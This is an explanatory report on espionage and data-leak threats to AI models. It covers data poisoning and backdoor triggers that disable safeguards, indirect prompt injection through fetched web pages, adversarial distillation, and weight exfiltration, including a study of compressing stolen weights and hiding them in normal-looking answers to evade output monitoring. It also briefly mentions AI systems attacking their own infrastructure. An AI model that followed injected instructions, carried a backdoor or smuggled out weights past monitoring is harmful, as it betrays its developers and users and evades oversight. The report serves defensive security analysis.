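# Espionage and data-leak risks to AI models and training data

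## What can be stolen, leaked, imitated or poisoned

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) face several threats. A spy or a departing employee may steal a model or the know-how behind it. Staff may leak confidential documents by pasting them into a chatbot. A fraudster may imitate a manager's voice on the phone and persuade a colleague to hand over a password. Someone who wants a model to misbehave may plant material in its training data. These threats have little in common technically. The easiest way to understand them is to follow a model from its first data to its daily use and ask at each step what an adversary could take or alter.

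### The life of a model and its weak points

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures the mistakes and adjusts the weights a little each time. The finished weights fit into computer files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, divides the making and use of a model into six stages, which often overlap.

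Developers start by collecting training data, which is the text, images, sound or example answers the model learns from. They gather much of it from the open internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a usable form. An intruder could copy the collection, which is a serious loss if it includes medical records or licensed archives. But altering the data can be easier than stealing it, because so many of the sources are public. Planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes one way to do this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some publishers of datasets distribute only a list of web addresses. Without entering the developer's network, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and change the pages before the developer downloads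 them.

In pre-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model on this material for weeks or months, using very large numbers of specialised chips. Few organisations can afford this for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, and a thief who copies the resulting weights avoids the whole expense. The hard part for the thief is exfiltration, moving the stolen files out of the victim's network. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as a prime target but adds a second asset, algorithmic insights, meaning training methods, design innovations and evaluation results that make models better or cheaper to train. Controls on file transfers can't detect an engineer leaving with much of this knowledge in memory.

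Pre-training can also expose data through the model itself. A model may store passages from its training data closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Anyone who can query the model then has some chance of extracting those passages without access to the developer's servers.

In post-training, developers make this raw "base model" useful by fine-tuning it on chosen examples, then rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, often based on human ratings. The datasets at this stage are smaller and of higher quality than scraped web text, but they may come from many people, any of whom could insert something hostile. One possible result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST gives the example of a word or phrase that switches off a model's safeguards whenever a user includes it. Companies that adapt somebody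 else's model run a related risk, because the supplier may have built in a backdoor. According to NIST, researchers have found such backdoors that survive later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also belongs to this stage. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a legitimate way to make fine-tuning much cheaper. It becomes "adversarial distillation" when it violates the provider's terms and access limits.

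Developers next build the model into a product with a chat window, filters, web access and perhaps a connection to a firm's own documents. An attacker may then be able to reach those documents through the model. NIST traces much of the danger to one design flaw: language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page. When the product fetches the page to help answer a user's question, the model may follow the instruction as if the user had given it, and private information from that user's session then goes to the attacker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

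At deployment, some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which leaves no secret weights to steal, though the training data and methods may remain private. Others keep the weights and offer access through a chat page or an API, which lets outside programs send prompts to the model and receive its answers. A competitor can collect those answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Prompts include anything the user types or uploads, so an employee who uploads a draft contract to an outside provider has disclosed it to another company without any attack taking place.

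After release, developers study how people use the product and adjust it, often with further fine-tuning. Depending on its policy and its agreement with the customer, a provider may include users' prompts in that tuning. If it does, the draft contract becomes training data, and the points above about memorisation apply to it. Hostile users can also exploit this tuning by submitting material of their own.

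### Confidentiality, integrity and the cloned voice

Security specialists sort attacks by what the victim loses. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, uses the customary division into privacy, integrity and availability. Privacy here means that outsiders do not learn the secret, which most security writing calls confidentiality. Integrity means that the model behaves as its makers intended. Availability means that the service runs, and it has less to do with espionage.

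The theft of weights, algorithmic insights, training data or prompts is a loss of confidentiality. It is easy to overlook because the owner still has everything and the model can go on working normally. Nobody can recall a copied file. Poisoning damages integrity. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes attacks through prompts as transient, whereas poisoned data acts during learning and leaves a persistent fault in the model. The poisoner needs no knowledge of the model's internals, only of the sources that its developer might use. A developer who discovers the planted material can in principle retrain without it, at considerable cost. However, poisoning is hard to discover because a model with a backdoor may behave normally until someone supplies the trigger.

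Attacks on integrity and privacy are classified by the damage they do, so a single technique can belong to both categories. NIST lists backdoor poisoning under both, since the planted behaviour may be to leak data.

Voice cloning is the generation of speech that imitates a particular person from a recording. NIST's taxonomy reasonably omits it, since the attacker does not attack the victim's models. Instead, the attacker uses a familiar voice to deceive someone with access, such as a payments clerk, an administrator who resets passwords, or an engineer who can open the weights files. Voice cloning still belongs alongside theft in this report because a company that encrypts its weights can lose them through a deceived employee. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI-generated content in scams and fraud well documented, but find systematic data on its frequency and severity limited.

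NIST also leaves conventional attacks on computer systems to older taxonomies. One such attack is logging in with a stolen password and copying a model's weights. This is the simplest way to steal a model, but anyone who reads only the research on attacks against machine learning will miss it.

### Who would do it

Foreign intelligence services are the most demanding opponents. Gekker and colleagues describe state attackers who coordinate across campaigns, share tools and pursue long-term aims, while defenders often work in isolation. Some of the services' spying is done in person. *How Spies Operate*, a public page by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, distinguishes intelligence officers, who are trained members of a foreign service, from agents, whom officers recruit and run. Officers may work under cover as diplomats or trade delegates, or pose as business people, students or journalists.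 An engineer may therefore see no sign that a friendly stranger asking about training methods has ties to a government.

Other operations need only a network connection. MI5's *Introduction to Cyber* calls this kind of spying "computer network exploitation" and notes that it carries relatively little risk for the hostile state's officers. Malicious software that disrupts or damages systems has a separate name, "computer network attack".

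Competitors want to save time and research costs. They can hire a rival's staff, which is normal business practice unless the new employees bring files with them, or they can query the rival's model through its API. Criminals want money, and a faked voice that persuades a clerk to make a transfer may be more useful to them than model weights they lack the hardware to run.

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, alone or for someone else. *Espionage it still happens and it still matters*, advice from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), warns employers that pre-employment screening and vetting are not enough on their own. Unlike insiders, careless staff intend no harm and may not knowingly break any rule, but they still cause a loss of confidentiality when they put a secret document into a prompt.

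These categories overlap. An engineer who copies files before moving to a firm abroad is an insider who helps a competitor, and may also be working for a state. State involvement can be the hardest part to prove publicly. Gekker and colleagues think the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source, but that publicly credible proof is harder to produce. The protection needed also depends on the type of attacker, so the research organisation RAND grades the security of model weights in five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each level should stop.

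### Services that spy and services that protect

Public warnings about these risks come from agencies with different jobs. A foreign intelligence service gathers information abroad, while a domestic security service protects the country against foreign spies and other threats. According to MI5's history pages, Captains Vernon Kell and Mansfield Cumming set up Britain's joint Secret Service Bureau in October 1909 amid concern about German espionage. They then split the work between Kell's division, which handled counter-espionage within the British Isles and became MI5, and Cumming's, which handled intelligence overseas and became MI6.

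France has a similar pair of services, the DGSE for external security and the DGSI for internal security. *Le renseignement à l'ère du numérique* (Chemins de mémoire, 2023) also lists separate services for military intelligence, defence security, customs and illicit finance. Céline Berthon, the head of the DGSI, told the Assemblée nationale that her service covers the civil sphere and the defence security service, the DRSD, covers the military one. The DGSI would therefore normally be responsible for an AI start-up in Paris, and the DRSD for a weapons laboratory.

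The DGSI's *Notre histoire* defines counter-espionage as detecting, identifying, reporting and obstructing the intelligence activities of foreign states. Read strictly, this excludes theft by a private competitor with no government behind it. American law uses the broader term counterintelligence, which the United States Code's *Definitions* (2023) extend to protection against sabotage and assassination as well as espionage. Protecting an American company's training data from poisoning by a foreign state would therefore plausibly count as counterintelligence, even if the state stole nothing.

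Cyber agencies also give security advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises businesses, other organisations and the public on securing their computers and networks. The National Protective Security Authority, which MI5's *What We Do* describes as the service's protective security arm, advises organisations on how to keep themselves safe.

The differences affect how much confidence a warning deserves. A security service's threat assessment, its judgement of who may do what harm and how likely it is, may draw on investigations that the service cannot disclose. A cyber agency writes to change what companies do, and can recommend a precaution against an attack long before anyone has suffered one. Governments that warn of foreign espionage also run their own intelligence services.

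### The kinds of evidence

Court records document some of these threats, but the evidence for others is little more than laboratory experiments or an agency's assertions. Even court records need careful reading, because a prosecutor's charge is an unproven claim. Press allegations may never reach a court.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that many published attacks rely on gradients, calculations of how a tiny change in an input or a weight shifts the model's error, and doubts that real attackers work this way. NIST states that researchers and others have demonstrated increasingly sophisticated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions. Both can be right, because a successful demonstration shows that a method works outside the laboratory but doesn't show that a spy has used it.

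Published cases probably understate the number of attacks. Gekker and colleagues say that only a fraction of attacks are publicly disclosed, especially when the targets are as valuable as frontier models. This is plausible, since victims have reasons to keep quiet, but outsiders cannot check it. Several of the authors also work for companies that sell AI security services and, as they disclose, could profit if others adopt their recommendations.

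| Threat | What the victim loses | Who would do it | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Confidentiality of the finished model | Foreign services, criminals, insiders | Agency judgements; engineering studies of attack routes |
| Theft of algorithmic insights | Confidentiality of methods and design know-how | Insiders, competitors, foreign services | Court records; press reports |
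| Adversarial distillation | Exclusive hold on the model's abilities | Competitors | Usage records of the providers |
| Theft or extraction of training data | Confidentiality of private or licensed material | Intruders, or anyone who can question the model | Experiments |
| Confidential documents in prompts | Confidentiality of the documents | Careless staff; attackers who exploit connected systems | Case reports; usage logs |
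| Voice cloning | Certainty about who is calling, then money, passwords or files | Criminals, foreign services | Case reports; listening tests |
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Integrity of the model | Anyone able to place material in its sources; suppliers of data or models | Experiments |

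## How intelligence and security agencies assess the threat

Much of the public evidence that spies want to steal AI models comes from government agencies, which seldom disclose the intelligence behind their warnings. Outsiders cannot check that intelligence, but they can learn how analysts reach their judgments and what degree of probability they mean by "likely" or "almost certainly".

### From secret reports to a judgement

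Analysts combine open sources, such as research papers, company announcements and the press, with secret ones, such as intercepted messages, agents inside foreign governments, tools that intruders left behind in hacked networks, and reports from allied services. If an agent reports that a foreign ministry has ordered its hackers to steal a company's model weights, the analyst must ask whether the agent could have known this, whether the order still stands, and whether the ministry planted the story. Even if the report is true, the hackers may not be skilled enough to succeed.

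American intelligence analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The directive requires them to describe the quality of their sources, including age, access and possible bias, and to keep reported information separate from their own assumptions. They must also consider other explanations and point out where a major judgement has changed since the last one they published, and they may not shape a judgement to suit a policy.

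For probabilities, analysts have to use a fixed scale. The directive offers two sets of words and discourages mixing them.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80 to 95% |
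| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95 to 99% |

An analyst who calls a theft "likely" may think it has only a 55 percent chance of happening, which is lower than many readers will assume.

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on their reasoning and how much good source material they have, not on how likely the event is. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. An analyst might judge that a company's weights will probably attract a theft attempt this year, but with low confidence because the judgement relies on a single human source. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers easily confuse them. But the directive does not define "high" or "low" confidence, and American agencies have long disagreed about what the levels should measure.

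In 2002 the American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in an estimate that used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, which led to the directive that contains these rules. The directive does not cover purely law enforcement information, so a police warning that draws only on a criminal investigation need not follow the scale. It also does not apply outside the United States.

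### What stays secret

An agency that publishes its evidence may lose the source. If the US government announced that a foreign intelligence service had ordered the theft of a particular company's model weights, that service would know that somebody had read its messages or revealed the order. Public assessments therefore include the agencies' judgements but little of the sourcing that ICD 203 requires in the full versions.

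The best-known example is the yearly report on worldwide threats that US law requires the intelligence agencies to produce. For ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published on 18 March, analysts used information available up to 14 March. In the foreword, they offer policymakers "additional information in a classified setting", but other readers have only the published wording to interpret.

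In the cyber section, ODNI reports that a hacking group linked to Iran "claimed responsibility" for an attack on an American medical technology company. The group also claimed to have erased 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data. ODNI does not confirm any of these claims, though a newspaper summary could easily present them as findings.

It is hard to interpret a public assessment that omits the theft of AI models. The analysts may have no evidence of it, may consider other threats more urgent, or may have information they cannot publish.

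### The American assessments of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 edition, ODNI (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" (at least 95 percent probability on the scale above) has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The same passage lists lawful and unlawful ways China speeds up its science and technology generally, including investment, the acquisition and theft of intellectual property, cyber operations, talent recruitment, and international collaboration. The passage comes close to an official statement that China steals AI technology, but it does not mention model weights or any AI company.

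ODNI supports its assessment with two figures. The first is that China has stolen "hundreds of gigabytes" of intellectual property from Asian, European and North American firms. Volume is a poor measure of how many thefts occurred or how valuable the data was. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes, so a single theft could account for the whole amount, while a document describing a valuable training method might take up less than one megabyte. The second figure is that Chinese entities were involved in "as much as" 80 percent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. That figure is an upper limit, covers all industries, and can include only cases that were discovered.

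The 2026 US threat assessment gave AI more prominence than the previous year's edition. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme, increasingly treated in strategic terms. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a shift towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as components of national power. In its AI section, ODNI calls China the most capable competitor and repeats the 2030 goal. It lists China's advantages as talent, large datasets, government funding and partnerships abroad, but no longer mentions theft. The section also doesn't mention poisoned training data or leaks through chatbots, and the cyber section does not mention AI companies.

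The cyber section is useful to an AI company mainly for identifying who might attack it. ODNI considers China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and private networks, and Russia a persistent and advanced one. North Korea uses false credentials to get its IT workers hired by unsuspecting companies. ODNI adds that North Korea's growing use of insiders threatens even targets with stronger defences. A well-protected AI company is such a target, though ODNI says North Korea's motives are money and help for its weapons programmes.

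The 2026 edition is also vaguer about particular operations. In 2025, ODNI named Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain footholds in critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, the hacking of American telecommunications networks, but the 2026 cyber section mentions neither. The National Interest (2026), a foreign policy magazine, gave the edition's analysis of the cyber landscape a strong grade but criticized it for hedging on specific ongoing cyber operations. Defense One noted that the edition omits disinformation. A year earlier, ODNI had judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and "imitate personas", which is similar to the impersonation threat that companies face.

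The March 2026 edition omits the passage on Chinese theft of AI technology, but this does not mean the theft had stopped. The drafters may have cut the passage when they reorganised the edition more by type of threat, moved it to the classified version, or left it out to avoid irritating Beijing, with which President Trump had reached an agreement in Busan the previous October. The AI section does not explain the change, although ICD 203 directs analysts to explain changes in their major judgements. That September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI were more specific, issuing a joint advisory on the copying of models through their answers.

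### France, Britain and East Asia

The DGSI, France's domestic security service, publishes leaflets of a few pages for company managers, called "flashes". Each one describes incidents at French firms, comments on them and gives advice. Flash number 117, *Risques associés à l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle dans le monde professionnel* (2025), covers three companies. Staff at one had put confidential documents through a foreign AI tool, and a manager at another took a video call from a faked version of his boss.

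The remaining company was expanding abroad and used an AI tool made by a foreign firm to vet possible business partners. Short of time and unaware of the tool's possible biases, it followed every assessment without further checks. Whoever controlled such a tool could influence a company's choice of partners. The DGSI's commentary deals with bias, invented facts and users who stop paying attention, and does not allege that anyone manipulated the tool in this way.

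None of the three accounts describes a proven act by a foreign state. Two are about careless use, and the third is about an attempted fraud by an unidentified caller. Data poisoning appears only in a general list of attack techniques, without an example. To protect the firms, the service removes every detail that could identify them, and it names no tool or foreign country. Managers can recognise their own habits in the accounts, but nobody outside the service can check them or tell how many reports it chose them from.

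ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, starts its assessment with the system that needs protecting. On 11 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, it ran a crisis exercise for more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities. They worked through two scenarios in which an attacker compromises the AI supply chain, the outside data, models and software that go into a system. The exercise built on an earlier risk analysis that ANSSI led and 19 international partners co-signed. ANSSI published the lessons in *AI & Cyber* (2025).

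The participants first stressed that an AI system is above all an information system and needs ordinary security first, a point often lost in discussions of exotic attacks. They then said that AI adds problems of its own: data vendors and model suppliers lengthen a supply chain that companies already struggle to control, little information circulates about vulnerabilities in AI systems, and some models are so opaque that finding a fault may be impossible. The recommendations include protecting weights against manipulation and unauthorised extraction, and watching for poisoned data, so ANSSI covers threats to AI itself more directly than the American assessment of 2026 does.

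A risk analysis, however, identifies what could fail and how badly, not who is attacking. Nineteen co-signatures show that many governments agree on what to guard, but provide very little evidence about how often anyone attacks it.

Britain similarly divides the work between MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A British AI company needs advice from both, because the recruitment methods MI5 describes can defeat good technical security.

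In East Asia, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and Taiwan's National Security Bureau have warned about Chinese chatbots. China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, warns its own public about leaks through AI tools and about poisoned training data. Agencies everywhere worry that the provider of an online chatbot, and perhaps the provider's government, may be able to read users' prompts, but which providers an agency singles out depends a good deal on which governments it fears.

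Rival services describe the same danger, which is some evidence that it is real. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the services can all read the same technical literature and privacy policies, and they can issue the warning without having caught a spy.

The American and French publications differ most in what they let a reader check:

| Publication | Threat it stresses | Whom it names | Evidence it contains |
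|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, 2025 | Theft and hacking in support of China's technology goals | China, with two hacking campaigns | Two totals, without victims or sources |
| ODNI, 2026 | Rivalry over AI leadership; hacking of American networks in general | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, ransomware groups | Judgements, with few details of incidents |
| DGSI, December 2025 | Careless use of foreign AI tools; impersonation | No company, tool or foreign country | Three anonymous cases |
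| ANSSI, February 2025 | Compromise of the AI supply chain | No particular attacker in its recommendations | Lessons from an exercise |

### Counting suspicious contacts

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) publishes something that looks more like a measurement of the threat. It supervises security at cleared contractors, which are companies that do classified work for the government. If a stranger offers an engineer at one of these companies well-paid consulting work and then asks about a restricted design, the company should send DCSA a suspicious contact report.

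In its 2026 count, DCSA recorded about 2,900 incidents of foreign targeting, up roughly 7 percent from more than 2,700 the year before. Over the same period, suspicious contact reports fell by nearly a third, from about 32,000 to more than 22,000. If each incident stems from one report, the share of reports that passed the agency's screening rose from about 8 percent to 13 percent.

The totals could reflect more activity by foreign services, fewer trivial reports from companies, or a change in how the agency screened reports.

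The agency's officials give different numbers. David Cattler, who headed the agency in August 2025, cited 3,000 to 4,000 serious cases among the 32,000 reports, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Air University's *Agency protects DoD classified work from adversaries* gives 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of 30,000 contacts a year. The differences could reflect different years or different meanings of "serious" and "credible". Either way, they are much larger than the rise from 2,700 to 2,900.

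Comparison with earlier years is also difficult. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* gives a total of 6,026 reports for fiscal year 2018. This includes only reports the agency considered suspicious, meaning there was at least an even chance that someone had sought unauthorised access or tried to compromise an employee. About half of the reports that only just met this threshold would be innocent. The total is not directly comparable with the recent figure of 22,000, which counts reports the agency received, before any screening.

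The counts also depend on the agency's own publicity. With the 2026 findings, DCSA launched its "Your Work is Their Target" campaign to urge companies to file more reports. If the campaign succeeds, the next total will rise even without a change in foreign services' behaviour.

The agency's count is even less suited to measuring espionage against AI. Its reports come from cleared contractors, so it normally doesn't count an approach to an engineer at an uncleared AI company. The technologies it lists as most sought after include aeronautic systems and software, and the software category could group attempts to get training code for a language model with attempts to get flight controls. The methods it lists, such as paid consultations with experts (21 percent) and misuse of business partnerships (16 percent), involve contact with a person, but an intruder who uses a stolen password to copy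 weights over the network may not contact anyone.

The agency reviews only some of the facilities it supervises each year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, about one for every three of the around 13,000 facilities it supervises. The agency documented 815 security violations that year.

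Finally, counting incidents is a poor way to measure the threat, because an incident is an approach or an attempt, and most attempts presumably fail. The count gives a clumsy message to an engineer the same weight as the successful theft of a frontier model, which would be counted only if someone noticed it. The count is still useful for showing contractors which approaches to expect.

### How much weight to give the warnings

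Intelligence and security agencies can draw on more evidence than any company or university, which usually sees only the intruders in its own network. An agency may see the same intruders in many networks, sometimes read their messages, and hear from victims who would never go public. ODNI can draw on such evidence when it names China as the most active cyber threat, and it would be a mistake to dismiss that judgement because the evidence is secret.

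The analysts also report judgments that make threats look smaller, which is some evidence that they aren't only trying to alarm readers. In the 2026 edition, they judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and that talk of an "adversary alignment" among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea overstates how closely the four cooperate.

Access to secrets did not prevent intelligence agencies' error over Iraq's weapons. Agencies still have an incentive to warn, because they face an inquiry if they miss an attack but can say the warning worked if a predicted attack never comes. Many warnings also give no date or probability, so nobody can later work out how often the agency was right.

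Agencies also have their own interests when they describe a threat. Cattler, in the remarks that ALXnow reported, expected his agency to issue more clearances, vet more people and run more training. He may well be right that this is needed, but it would also make his agency bigger. Politics can affect the text as well. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told a House committee that she was presenting the intelligence agencies' assessment, not her own views. Yet the foreword to that assessment attributes the success of border enforcement to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", which reads more like campaign material than the neutral analysis that ICD 203 requires. This does not discredit the pages on AI, but it shows that having a rule on political independence does not ensure that agencies follow it.

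The agencies are most trustworthy on who is trying to steal technology and how, because access to secret information helps most with those questions. They are much less trustworthy on how often this happens and how much AI companies have lost, because the public figures are either missing or, like the contact reports, compiled for other purposes.

Companies can check some of the agencies' advice themselves. The DGSI warns that free chatbots often use prompts for training, and managers can confirm this in the provider's terms. The case for its recommendation to favour French AI tools is more mixed. Keeping data in France reduces its exposure to foreign laws but does not protect it from a hacker who has the password, and the recommendation also helps French suppliers.

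## Engineering studies of how model weights could be stolen

To steal model weights, a thief has to get into the company's network, reach the servers that hold the weights and move a very large file out before anyone stops the transfer. Engineers can study how hard each step is without access to secret intelligence. Much of their published work builds on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which catalogues the possible attacks and describes what it would take to stop them.

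RAND concentrated on weights partly because stealing them spares a thief the expense of training a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who holds the finished weights pays only to run them, at an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. The other reason was that a company can confine weights more easily than a model's design, since few employees need to read the weights in full and many engineers have to know the design.

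### RAND's catalogue of attacks

The research team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

The team used these interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. A vector made the list if the team found that attackers had used it successfully on real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of real cases that were not public.

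| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the victim has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
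| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Most of these methods are not specific to AI. An attack on the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. An employee at an AI company could also fail to install an update.

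RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with basic security. The experts rated eight vectors as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company that has dealt only with criminals may never have prepared for those eight.

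The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so RAND roughly estimated the middle of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, suppliers, recruited staff and the abilities of the best intelligence services, the threats a frontier AI company has the least experience with.

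### The five security levels

The five levels correspond to the five classes of attacker, so a company at SL3 should be able to withstand OC3 attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
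| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

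SL2 is mostly good standard practice and leaves a large gap, because RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3, the company reduces the number of people with access to the weights. Those who remain use the model through software, without receiving the file itself. The company also checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

At SL4, a company builds its most important protections into hardware because it no longer trusts ordinary software to provide them. The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends a lot on the attacker's priorities. RAND assumes that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but reserve their greatest effort for a handful of targets. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable because companies still had to develop some of the required technology and would probably need help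 from national security agencies.

Encryption protects stored weights, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, which gives an intruder a chance to copy them. Confidential computing closes this gap by keeping the weights readable only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. RAND also recommended a dedicated hardware device to hold the weights and allow only limited kinds of use. Two years later, when Gekker and colleagues had experts rank the most important priorities for AI security in 2026, confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof weight module eighth.

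Gekker and colleagues also want researchers to prepare for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. RAND's five classes describe operations by people and institutions, so they do not cover such attacks.

### File size and outgoing traffic

The size of the weights gives them some protection. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Companies often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, and at four bits per weight the file size and both times fall to a quarter.

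Chatbot answers are tiny compared with the weights, so a company can cap the outgoing traffic from its servers at roughly what its customers need. A lower cap means a thief must stay hidden for longer to copy the weights out. RAND puts hardware-enforced limits at SL4, where the company has to assume that an intruder can defeat a limit set in software. The experts argued heatedly about whether such caps are extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, or ineffective and very disruptive.

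A cap on outgoing data protects a popular service least, because it must leave room for all the answers users receive. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 3 terabytes a day in total. A thief who could use all of that allowance would need only 16 hours to move the 2-terabyte model, so the company must also check that the outgoing data consists of answers.

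### How compression changes the sum

Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who has already reached the unencrypted weights on a server but cannot plug in a drive. The company inspects everything that leaves the server. The intruder therefore has to hide pieces of the file inside normal-looking answers, sent to accounts that the intruder controls. The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

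where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the company has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues use the example of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, roughly calibrated to GPT-4. They assume the thief can use up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of the output, with a 0.1 percent risk of detection each day. At those upper limits, if users receive only text, stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days (more than 16 years) and has about a 0.25 percent chance of success. Compressing the model 32-fold shortens the theft to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83 percent. If each user also receives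 one image a day, the time falls from 118 days to less than four.

The experiments tested how far a thief could compress a model. A company that compresses its own model needs it to run quickly right away, which has limited high-quality compression to about fourfold, but a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. Brown and colleagues divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. They did the same with the remaining errors, up to four times, and then retrained the model on public text.

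This worked well on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. At 1.15 bits per weight, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. AQLM, a leading method for ordinary compression, left the model at 23.5 percent, which is no better than guessing. The repair used one billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.01 percent of the original training data. Brown and colleagues also retrained a model with random weights in the same way, and it stayed at chance level, so the repaired model's abilities must have come from the compressed file.

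The other results are less alarming. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, although Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold. Their theft calculation assumes 32-fold compression, or half a bit per weight, but the model's score had already dropped to 48.4 percent at 0.58 bits. The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at 1.52 bits, but its retraining was much shorter, so the two models are hard to compare.

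Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model could still answer questions. Frontier models are even larger, and nobody can infer how one would behave after compression from one good result on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

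For the one-trillion-weight model, the different levels of compression would give these times:

| Bits per weight | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | Evidence that the model still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | Uncompressed |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | Companies already run models this way |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 32 hours | Tests on one small model, after retraining |
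| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Similarity of weights only |

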